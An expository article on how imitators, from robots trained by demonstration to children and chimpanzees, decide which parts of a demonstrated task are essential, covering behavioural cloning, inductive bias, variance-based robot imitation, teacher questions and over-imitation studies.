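# What to copy from a demonstration: how imitators decide which parts of a task are essential

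## What a demonstration leaves undecided

Imitation is learning a task by watching someone else do it. Children and apes learn this way, and engineers train robots, driving programs and language models on recorded examples of people at work. In all these cases, the demonstration includes details that the task doesn't require. The demonstrator works with a particular hand, at a particular speed, in a particular room, and rarely says which of these details matter.

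When a person picks up a cup and puts it on a saucer, a watcher could copy the object (this cup, any cup, anything that holds liquid), the place (this saucer, any saucer, that spot on the table whatever is there), the path of the hand, the speed, or the use of the right hand. The watcher could also copy only the result, a cup standing on a saucer, and reach it by any route. Each of these matches what the person did, but they can lead to different actions when the situation changes. If somebody slides the saucer ten centimetres to the left, a watcher who learned the path sets the cup down on the bare table.

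### Demonstrations, policies and features

A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, usually what they observed and what they did at each moment. When a person steers a robot arm by remote control, the record holds the camera images and joint angles, along with the person's commands. Imitation learning means training a system to act from such records instead of from rewards or written rules. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that turns what the system observes into what it does.

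Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as ordinary regression. A loss function measures the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, and training reduces that gap across the whole dataset. Nothing in the calculation represents what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A cup-placing policy therefore lowers its loss by reproducing a needless wobble of the wrist as well as by releasing the cup above the saucer.

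An essential feature is a part of the situation or action that must be right for the task to succeed, while an incidental feature of the demonstration could change without harm. When someone sets down a cup, most people would consider the cup ending upright essential and the colour of the tablecloth incidental. But which features are essential depends on the person's goal, which the movement alone does not reveal. For example, a trainee waiter who has to serve from the right also needs to copy the side from which the cup is placed.

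### What to imitate and how to imitate

*Robot Programming by Demonstration*, a handbook chapter by Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), divides the problem into four questions: what to imitate, how, when, and whom. Most research has gone into the first two. "What to imitate" is the question of which features of the demonstration matter for achieving the task. "How to imitate", also known as the correspondence problem, is the question of how to carry a movement over to a different body. A gripper with two flat fingers, for example, cannot hook one of them through the handle of a cup, so it has to hold the cup some other way even if it is clear what should happen to the cup.

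In *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2005) had a person face a small humanoid robot across a table marked with two coloured dots. Five times, the person reached across the body to touch the far dot. The robot's arm was too short to both copy this gesture and reach the dot. To decide what to preserve, the program measured how much each variable had changed over the five repetitions. The joint angles, the path of the hand, its distance from the dot and the choice of arm had all hardly changed, so by that measure they mattered about equally. The researchers then set the priorities by hand. With equal priorities, the robot copied the gesture and fell short of the dot. With the dot ranked first, it reached for the dot with the other, nearer arm. They concluded that a robot cannot get such rankings from passive observation alone and needs feedback or explicit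 teaching. A robot with longer arms could have reproduced the whole demonstration without revealing that the ranking was missing.

### Why more examples do not settle it

Suppose the watcher describes the cup scene with ten yes-or-no features, such as right hand, blue saucer, slow movement and full cup. Each feature is either essential or incidental, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of essential features. One demonstration eliminates none of them, because no feature has varied yet. A second successful demonstration with the left hand eliminates the half that include the right hand, leaving 512. Each further feature that varies halves the number again. If only three features have varied after twenty demonstrations, 2⁷ = 128 sets remain, and a hundred more demonstrations in which the other seven features stay the same will not reduce that number.

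This is the simple case, in which each feature either matters or doesn't, regardless of the others. Real rules have conditions (the left hand is fine if the cup is empty). If any such rule is allowed, then a rule is any way of sorting the 1,024 possible situations into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to do that, a number with 309 digits.

Billing and Hellström (2010), in *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration*, describe a robot arm whose tip moves across a table and stops above a green cube. The learner could be meant to copy the path, or to reach the end point by any path. The end point could be a fixed position on the table, a position relative to where the arm started, or wherever the cube is, and the target could be any cube or any green object. Several demonstrations would remove some of the ambiguity, but in general the learner cannot tell which reading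 is right without further information. Billing and Hellström add that it cannot even list the readings until someone has specified which variables are relevant.

A single demonstration can fit many preferences, even when only a few variables describe the task. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes the route of a robot carrying a coffee mug by five features, such as distance from the laptop and tilt of the mug. A user might want more of each feature, less of it, or not care, which gives 242 different preferences. If the user demonstrates a curved route past a laptop, they might want the robot to stay close to the person, keep away from the laptop, or both, or they might just prefer curved routes.

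Features that always go together are worse, because then the amount of data makes no difference. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, consider a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup which always stands beside a bowl. To put numbers on their example, suppose the bowl is always 10 cm to the left of the cup. "Reach to where the cup is" and "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" both fit every demonstration. So does every weighted average of the two, so infinitely many rules fit without error. With the cup at 40 cm along the counter and the bowl at 30 cm, they all give 40 cm. If the bowl then moves to 60 cm and the cup stays put, the cup rule still gives 40 cm, but the bowl rule gives 70 cm and the equal average gives 55 cm, so both miss the cup.

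Dai and colleagues prove this in general for linear policies. The weights a policy learns can equal the correct weights plus any term that comes to zero on the training data, and that term is harmless as long as the old correlation holds. When they tried existing methods on the coffee task, the robot could learn to rely on the bowl, and it then failed when the bowl was gone. A driving program that learns to brake when the brake light is on makes much the same mistake.

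The moved bowl is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The world changed in that case, but a policy can also cause the shift through its own actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp. If the demonstrator never held the cup crookedly, the records don't show what to do from that position, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and the one after that more likely still. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how small deviations accumulate in this way until the behaviour no longer resembles the expert's. A policy can therefore predict the demonstrator's actions very accurately and still fail at the task.

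The two kinds of shift need different tests. Having the policy carry out the whole task will expose the accumulating errors. But if the bowl is in its usual place, neither that test nor a check against new demonstrations from the same kitchen will expose the bowl rule. To find it, a tester has to move the bowl, and so must already suspect that the policy depends on the bowl's position.

There is also a problem with the halving argument above. It assumed that a feature which varied across successful demonstrations is free to vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who carries a cup across a cluttered table while trying to keep it upright and avoid collisions. The cup passes the laptop at all sorts of distances. The person does care about the laptop, but attending to everything at once is hard. In their model, the probability that a person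 demonstrates a particular route is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the value of a feature along the route (distance from the laptop, say), θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how consistently the person attended to it. Caring and attending appear only as a product. If the person is indifferent, θ is zero. If the person was distracted, β is zero. Either way the term vanishes and the demonstrations come out the same, so no statistic computed from them can separate the two cases.

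The researchers propose having the robot ask. In their study, twelve people heard all four objectives at the start and were reminded of them before each round. Additional demonstrations improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted only when the robot first named the feature it was unsure about (the researchers made sure it named the right one). The estimate improved by 0.021, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best routes, and worsened by 0.018 when the demonstrations were unguided. These are small effects from a small study, but on average the unguided demonstrations did not convey what mattered, even though people had just been reminded of it.

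### The need for an inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the underlying argument in 1980, and it applies to any learner. Suppose there are ten places on the table where the cup could go, and the watcher has seen it go to place 3. If the watcher assumes nothing about which places are acceptable, any subset of the ten that contains place 3 fits the demonstration, and there are 2⁹ = 512 such subsets. Place 7 is in 256 of them and missing from the other 256, so the watcher can't tell whether it is acceptable. The same is true of every other place the watcher has not seen used. More examples don't settle the places that remain unseen. Even after successful demonstrations at nine of the ten places, two subsets are left, one that includes the tenth place and one that doesn't.

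A learner that treats all consistent rules alike can therefore only repeat its examples. To generalize, it needs what Mitchell called a bias, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. This is now usually called an inductive bias, and the term is neutral. Examples include a preference for simple rules and the assumption that neighbouring places on a table are probably alike.

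Billing and Hellström point out that a robot's designers introduce bias through the sensor readings the learner receives, the actions available to it, and the mathematical form of the policy. The designers add some of this bias on purpose, to make learning feasible, and some comes with the hardware. A robot with a black-and-white camera will generalise across saucers of every colour (or at least every colour of the same brightness) without having learned anything about colour.

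A small wheeled robot with a gripper illustrates how far bias can take a learner. A person steers it to a red cube, has it grip and lift the cube, drives it to a blue corner and has it put the cube down. The robot explains the recording in terms of six ready-made actions, such as "grip" and "move to object", so it has much less to work out than a learner that starts from raw camera images and motor speeds. After one demonstration, eight programs still fit, because the target could be any object, any red object, any cube or only red cubes, and the destination could be any coloured area or only the blue one. Bias has reduced a vast number of possible programs to these eight, but the robot still has to ask the person which one is right. The person chooses from a menu, selecting cubes of any colour and only the blue area.

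A stronger bias can speed up learning by restricting what the robot can learn, but the behaviours it rules out may include the one the teacher wants.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

A learner with the wrong bias for the task can err in two ways. It can over-generalise, applying a lesson to cases where the lesson does not hold, as when a horse frightened by one flapping plastic bag shies at everything that rustles. It can also under-generalise, failing to apply a lesson where it does hold, as when a robot that learned with a blue saucer does nothing useful with a white one.

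When a task has several features, the same learner can generalise too widely on one and too narrowly on another, so making it more or less cautious overall may not correct both errors. With only one feature, a learner that generalises too widely needs more caution, and one that generalises too narrowly needs less.

A robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025) shows this. The robot had to pull a particular book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The training demonstrations contained equal numbers of each pull, but the horizontal pulls were mostly in front of a white background and the vertical ones in front of another colour. When the researchers tested the policy with only the white background, it succeeded 44% of the time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that the policy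 often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and that book fell.

That single mistake involves both errors. The policy used the horizontal pull where it does not apply, so it over-generalised across an essential feature, the stacked book. It also failed to use the vertical pull where it was needed because the background was the wrong colour, which means it under-generalised across an incidental feature. Making the policy more or less cautious overall would not have addressed the cause. The researchers traced the failures to demonstrations that combined a horizontal pull with a white background and rebalanced the training set, and success rose to 84%.

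### What repetition proves

Mitchell's tie between subsets disappears once the learner also considers how likely the demonstrations would have been under each rule. By Bayes' theorem, the learner starts with the odds between two rules and multiplies them by the ratio of the demonstrations' probabilities under those rules.

With the same ten places, a watcher might begin at 99 to 1 in favour of "any of the ten will do" over "only this place will do", because people are seldom particular about exactly where a cup goes. The person then puts the cup at place 3. This was certain to happen if only place 3 is acceptable, but had a one in ten chance if any place will do and the person picks at random, so the odds fall by a factor of ten, to 9.9 to 1. A second demonstration at place 3 brings them to 0.99 to 1, or about even. A third brings them to 0.099 to 1, so the watcher now favours "only this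 place" by about ten to one.

Psychologists who model generalisation with Bayes' rule call this the size principle. If a reading allows k equally likely outcomes, each has a probability of 1/k, and a run of n demonstrations that fit the reading has a probability of 1/kⁿ. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger reading therefore favours the smaller one, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The principle also explains the effect of varied demonstrations. A single successful demonstration at place 8 would have eliminated "only place 3", and cups scattered over the whole table would have favoured the widest reading. If the places varied but the demonstrator always used the right hand, the learner would widen its rule for places and narrow it for hands.

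All of this assumes that the person picks at random. Suppose instead that the person puts the cup at place 3 because it is the nearest, and would do so whether or not the other nine were acceptable. Then the demonstration was certain under both readings, so the ratio is one and the odds stay at 99 to 1 however often the person repeats it. In an intermediate case, someone who takes the nearest place nine times in ten, and otherwise picks at random from all ten, ends up at place 3 with probability 0.91.

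| Demonstrations, all at place 3 | Picks at random | Usually takes the nearest | Always takes the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 90 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 82 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 75 | 99 |

The figures are the odds, to 1, that any place will do. The odds fall below even after two demonstrations if the person picks places at random, but only after 49 if the person usually takes the nearest place.

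The recordings are identical in all three columns, but the person's reason for choosing place 3 differs, and a record of observations and actions doesn't contain that reason. If a learner assumes the person picked at random when they really chose place 3 for convenience, it will turn a habit into a rule, and more demonstrations will only make it more confident. In the laptop problem, the reverse happened, and a learner took variation as a sign that the distance did not matter.

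A demonstrator who knows about this can help by deliberately varying whatever is free to vary. It would be rash to count on a learner, even a human one, to make the right assumption unprompted. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested whether people follow the size principle when they judge how far a property extends. They followed it more often when he made it explicit that the examples came from the category in question than when he left this open, but even then not consistently.

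## A humanoid robot that compares several demonstrations

Engineers can program a robot to treat repetition as evidence of what is essential, which people do not do consistently. In the mid-2000s, Aude Billard's group at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, programmed humanoid robots to treat whatever stays the same across demonstrations as essential and whatever varies as free to change.

In an early version, described in *Discovering optimal imitation strategies* (Billard, Epars and colleagues, 2004), a person moved coloured boxes on a table and repeated each task five times. The program counted which box the person moved, in which direction and with which hand. It then took the share of the most frequent option as the probability that this feature was the one to copy. Suppose all five moves involve the green box, but two go left and the others go in three different directions. The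 share is 100% for the box and 40% for the direction, so the robot should move the green box in any direction. The shares are not quite comparable, because with only two hands to choose from, the more frequent hand always accounts for at least three of the five moves, even if the person picks at random.

Counting works for features with a few distinct options. A hand's path never repeats exactly, so the group's later programs instead measured its variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

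### Teaching by moving the robot's arms

In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard taught three tasks to a HOAP-2, a small Fujitsu humanoid. In the chess task, the robot had to grasp the white queen and move it two squares forward. In the bucket task, it had to pick up a bucket with both hands and carry it to a particular spot. In the sugar task, it had to take a piece of sugar from a box and bring it to its mouth. An expert teacher stood behind the robot and moved its arms through each task while the motors offered no resistance. The teacher gave seven demonstrations each for the chess and bucket tasks, and four with each arm for the sugar task.

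This way of teaching avoids most of the correspondence problem, because the recorded joint angles are already the robot's own. The recordings contained nine joint angles, the positions of both hands in the room, the offset of each hand from the object's starting point, and whether each hand was open or closed. A hand's position and its offset differ only by the object's starting point, but having both is useful. If the bucket starts somewhere new in each demonstration, the hands close on it at different positions but at much the same offset.

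The researchers chose these variables themselves. They assumed that forces mattered less than positions, and the robot had no force sensors, so it could not have learned to grip gently from any number of demonstrations.

### From recordings to variances

Many of these numbers rise and fall together, so the program used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation. It kept enough combinations to cover at least 98% of the variation. Two combinations replaced the nine joint angles in the sugar task, where one arm usually stayed still, while the bucket task needed five.

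This step reduces the amount of data but restricts what the robot can do later. If the hands stayed in one plane in every demonstration, the shortened description cannot represent a movement out of that plane, so the robot cannot reach an object on a higher shelf.

Next, the program lined up the recordings in time using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses them until similar moments coincide. If a teacher grasps the bucket at step 30 in one demonstration and at step 40 in another, the hand's position at step 35 differs between the two recordings, even though only the timing changed.

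The program then summarised all the demonstrations of a task with a mixture of Gaussians. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread. With several variables it looks like an elongated cloud, and a row of such clouds can follow a movement from start to finish, each covering a stretch of time. Adding clouds improves the fit to the recordings but also adds parameters, so the program tried up to ten and chose the number using a criterion that balances the two. For the three tasks, it used four to seven clouds for each kind of movement data.

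The program could now calculate an expected position for any moment, along with a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and how the variables vary together. It weighted each cloud by how likely that cloud was to account for the moment. Taking the mean and variance of the recordings separately at each step would have produced jerky movements.

In the bucket task, the offsets between the hands and the bucket varied very little from step 30 to step 50 of 100, when the robot was grasping and holding the bucket. The positions of the hands in the room varied very little at the end, because the bucket always ended up in the same place. Without anyone having divided the task into parts beforehand, the program found that the first part depends on where the bucket is and the last part on where it has to go.

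### The metric of imitation

The robot still has to turn this information into a movement when the object is somewhere new. For that it needs a metric of imitation, a formula that scores how far a candidate movement departs from what mattered in the demonstrations. Calinon and colleagues used

H = (θ − θ̂)ᵀW₁(θ − θ̂) + (x − x̂)ᵀW₂(x − x̂) + (y − ŷ)ᵀW₃(y − ŷ)

where θ stands for the joint angles, x for the hand positions and y for the offsets from the object. The hats mark the values expected from the demonstrations. Each W is the inverse of the covariance matrix at that moment. For a single number, a term is just the squared deviation divided by the variance. A deviation of 2 cm therefore costs 4 where the variance is 1 cm², but only 0.04 where it is 100 cm².

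The program finds the movement that minimizes the cost function, given how the hands move when the joints turn and where the object is now. Because the cost function is quadratic, the program can calculate the best next step directly instead of searching for it.

Suppose someone moves the bucket 5 cm closer to the robot. As the hand approaches it, the usual hand position calls for 30 cm from the robot's body, while the usual offset from the bucket calls for 25 cm. At this stage the hand position had a variance of 100 cm² across the demonstrations and the offset had a variance of 1 cm². Leaving the joint angles aside, the best compromise weights each target by the inverse of its variance:

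(30 × 0.01 + 25 × 1) / (0.01 + 1) = 25.3 / 1.01 ≈ 25.05 cm

The hand goes almost exactly to where the bucket is. An ordinary average would have sent it to 27.5 cm, which is 2.5 cm from the bucket. At the end of the task, when the bucket has to reach its usual spot, the same calculation gives 29.95 cm if the variances are reversed. The handbook chapter by Billard and colleagues describes this calculation as multiplying two bell curves. The product is another bell curve, which peaks at the compromise, closer to the peak of the narrower curve.

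### How well it worked

The researchers tested the robot with objects in places the demonstrations had not covered. When the changes were small, it adapted its movements correctly in all three tasks. In the sugar task, the program calculated the best movement for each arm and used the better of the two. The robot's midline separated the sugar positions for which it chose the left arm from those for which it chose the right.

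*On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2006) describes an earlier version that used one arm and five demonstrations per task. This version also reached its targets, but the value of the cost function rose and the path became less straight as the target was placed further from its original position. Both papers illustrate this with three or four positions per task and don't give success rates over many trials.

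Both also stress that nobody explicitly programmed the goals of the tasks. That is true, but the researchers gave the program a good deal of help. In the 2006 version, they measured the hand's path relative to the goal, which was either the chess piece's final position or the robot's mouth. The program still had to work out when precision mattered, but it didn't have to discover that it should measure the path from that point rather than from the edge of the table.

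### Where variance misleads

Suppose the teacher puts the bucket in the same place before every demonstration. The hand's position and its offset from the bucket then differ by a constant, so they have the same variance at every moment. If the bucket later moves by 5 cm, the two targets get equal weight, and on their own they would put the hand at 27.5 cm, halfway between the old place and the new one. The joint angles, which also match the old place, pull the hand back further. The robot treats the bucket's incidental location as a requirement because it never varied.

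Calinon and colleagues knew that their method depended on the teacher. They write that an expert explores as much of the permitted variation as possible, while a naive user may repeat the task the same way each time.

Careless teaching causes the opposite error, as with the distracted person and the laptop. If a teacher in a hurry sets the bucket down anywhere within 10 cm of the right spot, its position varies widely across demonstrations, and the robot learns that the exact spot is unimportant.

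Small samples add noise even if the teacher does everything right. If positions follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a variance calculated from five demonstrations runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the calculated value. With 30 demonstrations, it narrows to between 0.63 and 1.8 times. A weight based on five demonstrations can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

A single demonstration has no variation, so a method that gives more weight to details that vary less would treat every detail as infinitely important. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005), in *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, used a single recording of a person arranging three blocks, and they had to choose in advance what the copy should preserve. For example, a simulated robot could keep the blocks' final positions relative to one another, or move each block the same distance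 and in the same direction as the person had. When the blocks started in a different layout, these choices led to different arrangements. Later methods that use one demonstration must also determine which details matter from something other than variation.

### Adding expert knowledge

Experts can narrow down beforehand what a robot might need to copy. Abdo, Spinello and colleagues (2014) gave a PR2, a two-armed research robot, ten demonstrations of reaching for a red cup (*Inferring What to Imitate in Manipulation Actions by Using a Recommender System*). The red cup's position varied, but a green and a blue cup stayed in the same places throughout. An earlier method by Abdo and others did not select features, so it learned that the green and blue cups had to be in those places. It failed when the layout differed substantially from the demonstrations.

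The new method starts from templates, which are short lists of features that tend to matter together, such as the position and orientation of the gripper relative to an object. Specialists in robot manipulation write these lists without knowing which action the robot will learn. They also write conditions for recommending a template, such as that the gripper moved an object. The program checks how precisely the demonstrations predict the end of the action from its start, using only one template's features. A feature that always ends at the same value contributes a factor of 1 to the template's likelihood, and a feature that ends at either of two values equally often contributes a factor of ½. The score combines this likelihood with a bonus for templates that include more features. The program chooses a template only when it is given the new layout, so it can choose different templates for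 the same demonstrations on different occasions.

The researchers tested each task in 500 simulated runs with new starting positions:

| Task | Success with 5 demonstrations | Success with all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a coaster | 75.8% | 93.6% (10) |
| Reach for the red cup | 74% | 88.8% (10) |
| Place a cup beside a plate, opposite the fork | 65% | 96% (12) |

For the red cup, a figure caption in the paper gives 92.6% instead of 88.8%.

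Looking at variables one at a time can also miss how the position of one object depends on another. The teacher placed the cup to the left of the plate in six demonstrations and to the right in the other six, always on the opposite side from the fork. The side mattered when the fork was on the table, but the cup's position relative to the plate varied so much that, taken alone, it would suggest either side was acceptable. With twelve demonstrations, the program increasingly chose a template that measured the cup's position relative to the fork. When the researchers removed the fork, the program often switched to a template based on the plate and put the cup on one side or the other in 82% of runs.

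The templates are an inductive bias that experts wrote down, so the program can't choose a feature that none of them thought to include. Abdo and colleagues also assume that the teacher makes no mistakes, so the templates don't solve the problem of careless teaching.

Teachers also give hints while they demonstrate. Parents, for example, exaggerate and repeat movements when showing something to an infant. *Effective Robot Task Learning by Focusing on Task-relevant Objects*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, describes a program that raises an object's relevance while the teacher is moving it and lets the relevance fade afterwards. The teacher can also shake an object to mark it as important for the whole task. Five people each demonstrated two block tasks, five times per task. The program identified the right sequence of actions in 22 of 25 demonstrations of one task and 16 of 25 of the other. In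 eight of the nine failures on the harder task, the program still treated a block as relevant after the person had finished with it.

### Asking the teacher

It may be simpler for the robot to ask whether a feature matters. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) began by studying what people ask when they learn from demonstrations. Twelve people watched two videos of each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as scooping with a block and tipping it over a bowl, and could ask the experimenter questions. They had to ask at least three questions per task but asked about ten, or about 41 each on average across the four tasks, so two demonstrations evidently left a lot unclear to human learners too. Of these questions, 82% were about features of the task, such as "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" Another 14% asked the experimenter to judge an action,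 and 4% asked for a further demonstration.

In a second study, 18 people taught three kitchen skills to a humanoid robot called Simon, giving two demonstrations of each. Simon then followed the researchers' script, asking about features, asking the person to judge its attempt, or asking for another demonstration. Thirteen of the 18 people thought the feature questions were the smartest, although ten found judging an attempt easiest. Including the time Simon took to ask, feature questions and requests to judge an attempt each took about 17 seconds, while requests for another demonstration took 31 seconds.

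These results describe how people experienced the questions. Simon wasn't running a learning algorithm, so the study couldn't measure whether the answers improved its performance. Each type of question was also paired with one skill, so participants' preferences may have been partly for the skill. A yes-or-no answer can also leave out a condition. One participant said yes to a question about pouring cereal, then noted in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box.

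A teacher's answer could directly change a variance-based model. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, give the example of a robot that has seen five demonstrations of pouring water into a cup and asks, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the teacher says no, the program increases the variance of the starting height, and the robot can try starting from much higher or lower without needing several demonstrations at different heights. If the teacher says that height matters at the end, the robot stays close to the final heights it has seen.

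No teacher wants to answer questions about every feature, so the robot has to choose which ones to ask about. Merker and colleagues, who studied the person distracted from the laptop, use variance to make this choice. A language model first selects the features that a person might care about. The program then compares each feature's variance in the demonstrations with its variance in simulations where a robot pursues or ignores that feature. If the variance is closer to that in the simulations where the robot ignores the feature, the robot asks about it, whereas the EPFL method would have treated it as free.

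This guards against errors from a careless teacher but not against the case where the bucket never moved, because low variance looks like deliberate control and the robot doesn't ask about it. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot also ask whether a variable that barely changes during the movement has to stay at that value.

### The principle in later work

Variance is no longer the usual way to decide what a robot should imitate. Many current policies are neural networks that learn from camera images, without a short list of variables to compare. Some specialised methods still use variance. *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026) uses it to set how firmly a robot guides its operator. Three demonstrations grasp a bottle from different angles, so the robot guides loosely in the direction that varies and the operator can choose the angle. The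 guidance is firmer when placing the bottle, because those demonstrations are more uniform.

In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) use low variance across demonstrations to identify where a task requires precision, and then score how well other policies perform the task. Their program identified the constraints with 94% accuracy across seven simulated tasks. It learned them from 30 demonstrations per task by a scripted demonstrator. The researchers randomised the objects' starting positions and varied the movements between the critical steps.

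## Children and chimpanzees copying unnecessary steps

The robots at EPFL could tell which details mattered only by checking whether they varied from one demonstration to the next. A child watching someone open a box can also see how the box works and think about why the person takes each step. These two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict, as when an adult deliberately performs a step that visibly does nothing.

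### A box with a useless hole

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, Horner and Whiten (2005) built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a bolt covering a hole in the top and a door covering a hole in the front. The demonstrator first removed the bolt and pushed a metal rod into the top hole, where a barrier stopped it from reaching anything. The demonstrator then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out a reward. With the clear box, an observer could see that pushing the rod into the top hole achieved nothing.

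Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six took part at a sanctuary in Uganda, along with 16 three- and four-year-olds in Scotland. Each saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, and then went through the same procedure with the other box. The researchers counted how many of the rod insertions went into the useless top hole. These are the medians:

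| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless step, then mostly dropped it once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box rarely used the top hole of either box. The children copied the useless step whichever box they had, even though the demonstrator had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and had left the room.

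The groups were small, with six chimpanzees for each order of boxes. But the main contrast has held up, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, a 2023 review, found that evidence of apes copying visibly irrelevant actions was still lacking. The chimpanzees did seem to imitate how the door was opened. It could be lifted or slid, and those that had seen it lifted used that method far more often than those that had seen it slid (medians of 96% and 33%).

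Psychologists call it emulation when an observer reproduces a result by its own means. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, used a task in which a person pours water from a bottle into a tube until a peanut at the bottom floats within reach. A chimpanzee without a bottle can get the same result by spitting water into the tube.

Over-imitation is the copying of actions that the observer could see were unnecessary for the goal. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, therefore don't count the copying seen with the opaque box, where nobody could tell which steps mattered. Over-imitation is a kind of under-generalisation, because the child accepts fewer ways of opening the box than would work. Emulation carries the opposite risk, because a chimpanzee that skips a step that looks useless will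 fail if the step does something out of sight.

### Infants and the lamp

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported that even 14-month-olds take the demonstrator's circumstances into account. An adult switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her holding a blanket around herself with both hands, as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group (9 of 13) touched the lamp with their heads, compared with 21% of those in the blanket group (3 of 14).

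The researchers proposed that infants assume an adult who uses her head when her hands are free must have a reason, so the head may have some advantage. If she is using her hands to hold a blanket, that explains why she uses her head, but the reason doesn't apply to an infant with free hands. Psychologists call this rational imitation. A watcher would need the same kind of inference to tell whether someone always puts a cup in the same place because it has to go there or because that place is nearest. All the infants also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the head touch added it to the obvious method.

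A team in Leipzig later found much the same difference, then showed that it might have a simpler cause. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when the researchers first let infants get used to seeing the adult with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. Her hands were still occupied during the demonstration, so infants who were reasoning about her constraints should have used their own hands. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* attributes the original result to infants being distracted by the blanket. When the researchers instead added a distraction to the hands-free version, 8 of 15 infants copied the head touch, which is too close to 10 of 14 to show an effect in groups this small.

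Another explanation, from Markus Paulus and colleagues, is that infants copy an action when the adult's posture resembles their own and the action has an effect, such as a light coming on. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that other explanations also fit Paulus and colleagues' results. In a 2017 study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, infants copied the head touch from memory but showed no sign of rational inference. Work by Gellén and Buttelmann, which Hoehl and colleagues review, did find selective copying at 14 months, but it disappeared during the second year. Older children copied the odd action whatever the adult's circumstances, often while looking at the adult.

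Several laboratories have found that infants copy an adult's use of her head less often when her hands are occupied. The Leipzig result makes it doubtful that they do so because they have worked out why she used her head.

### Do children think the steps are necessary?

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children over-imitate because they have mistaken beliefs about causes. In their view, a child who sees an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically treats each action as part of how the object works, even if the object is transparent.

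If that is right, children should find it hard to stop copying unnecessary steps. The researchers first trained three- to five-year-olds to spot "silly" steps, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised them for correct answers. An adult then showed them how to open a new, largely transparent puzzle object, including a useless step, and left the room. The children were much more likely to perform that step than children who had not watched the adult, with odds 147 times as high for one object and 5 times as high for another. Those who had done best in the training copied as often as the rest.

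Next, the experimenter told the children that the study was over and asked them to help by checking whether the toys were back inside the objects. He was in a rush, which gave them a reason to be quick. Copying of the unnecessary steps fell significantly for only one of the three objects. With a new group, he warned the children beforehand not to do anything "silly and extra", but the warning made no significant difference.

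Children stopped copying a useless action when a gap separated it from the useful one. The adult performed the useless action on one half of an object and the useful action on the other half. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. Without the connector, they did not perform it significantly more often than children who had not watched, although the comparison was small. Lyons and colleagues reason that children know an action can't work at a distance, so they could not have believed that this one was necessary. If children had been copying just for fun, the gap would have given them no reason to stop.

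Other results are harder to explain as a mistaken belief that the extra steps are necessary. When researchers asked five-year-olds why they would perform a useless step, many said they didn't know, although they could explain the useful one. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used simple, familiar objects to leave little room for confusion, but 62% of the children still copied an unnecessary action at least once, and older children did so more often. Children who had copied an action then rated it as sillier than did children who had left it out. Hoehl and colleagues also describe a study similar to the one with the hurried experimenter, in which most children switched to the efficient method once they thought the experiment was over.

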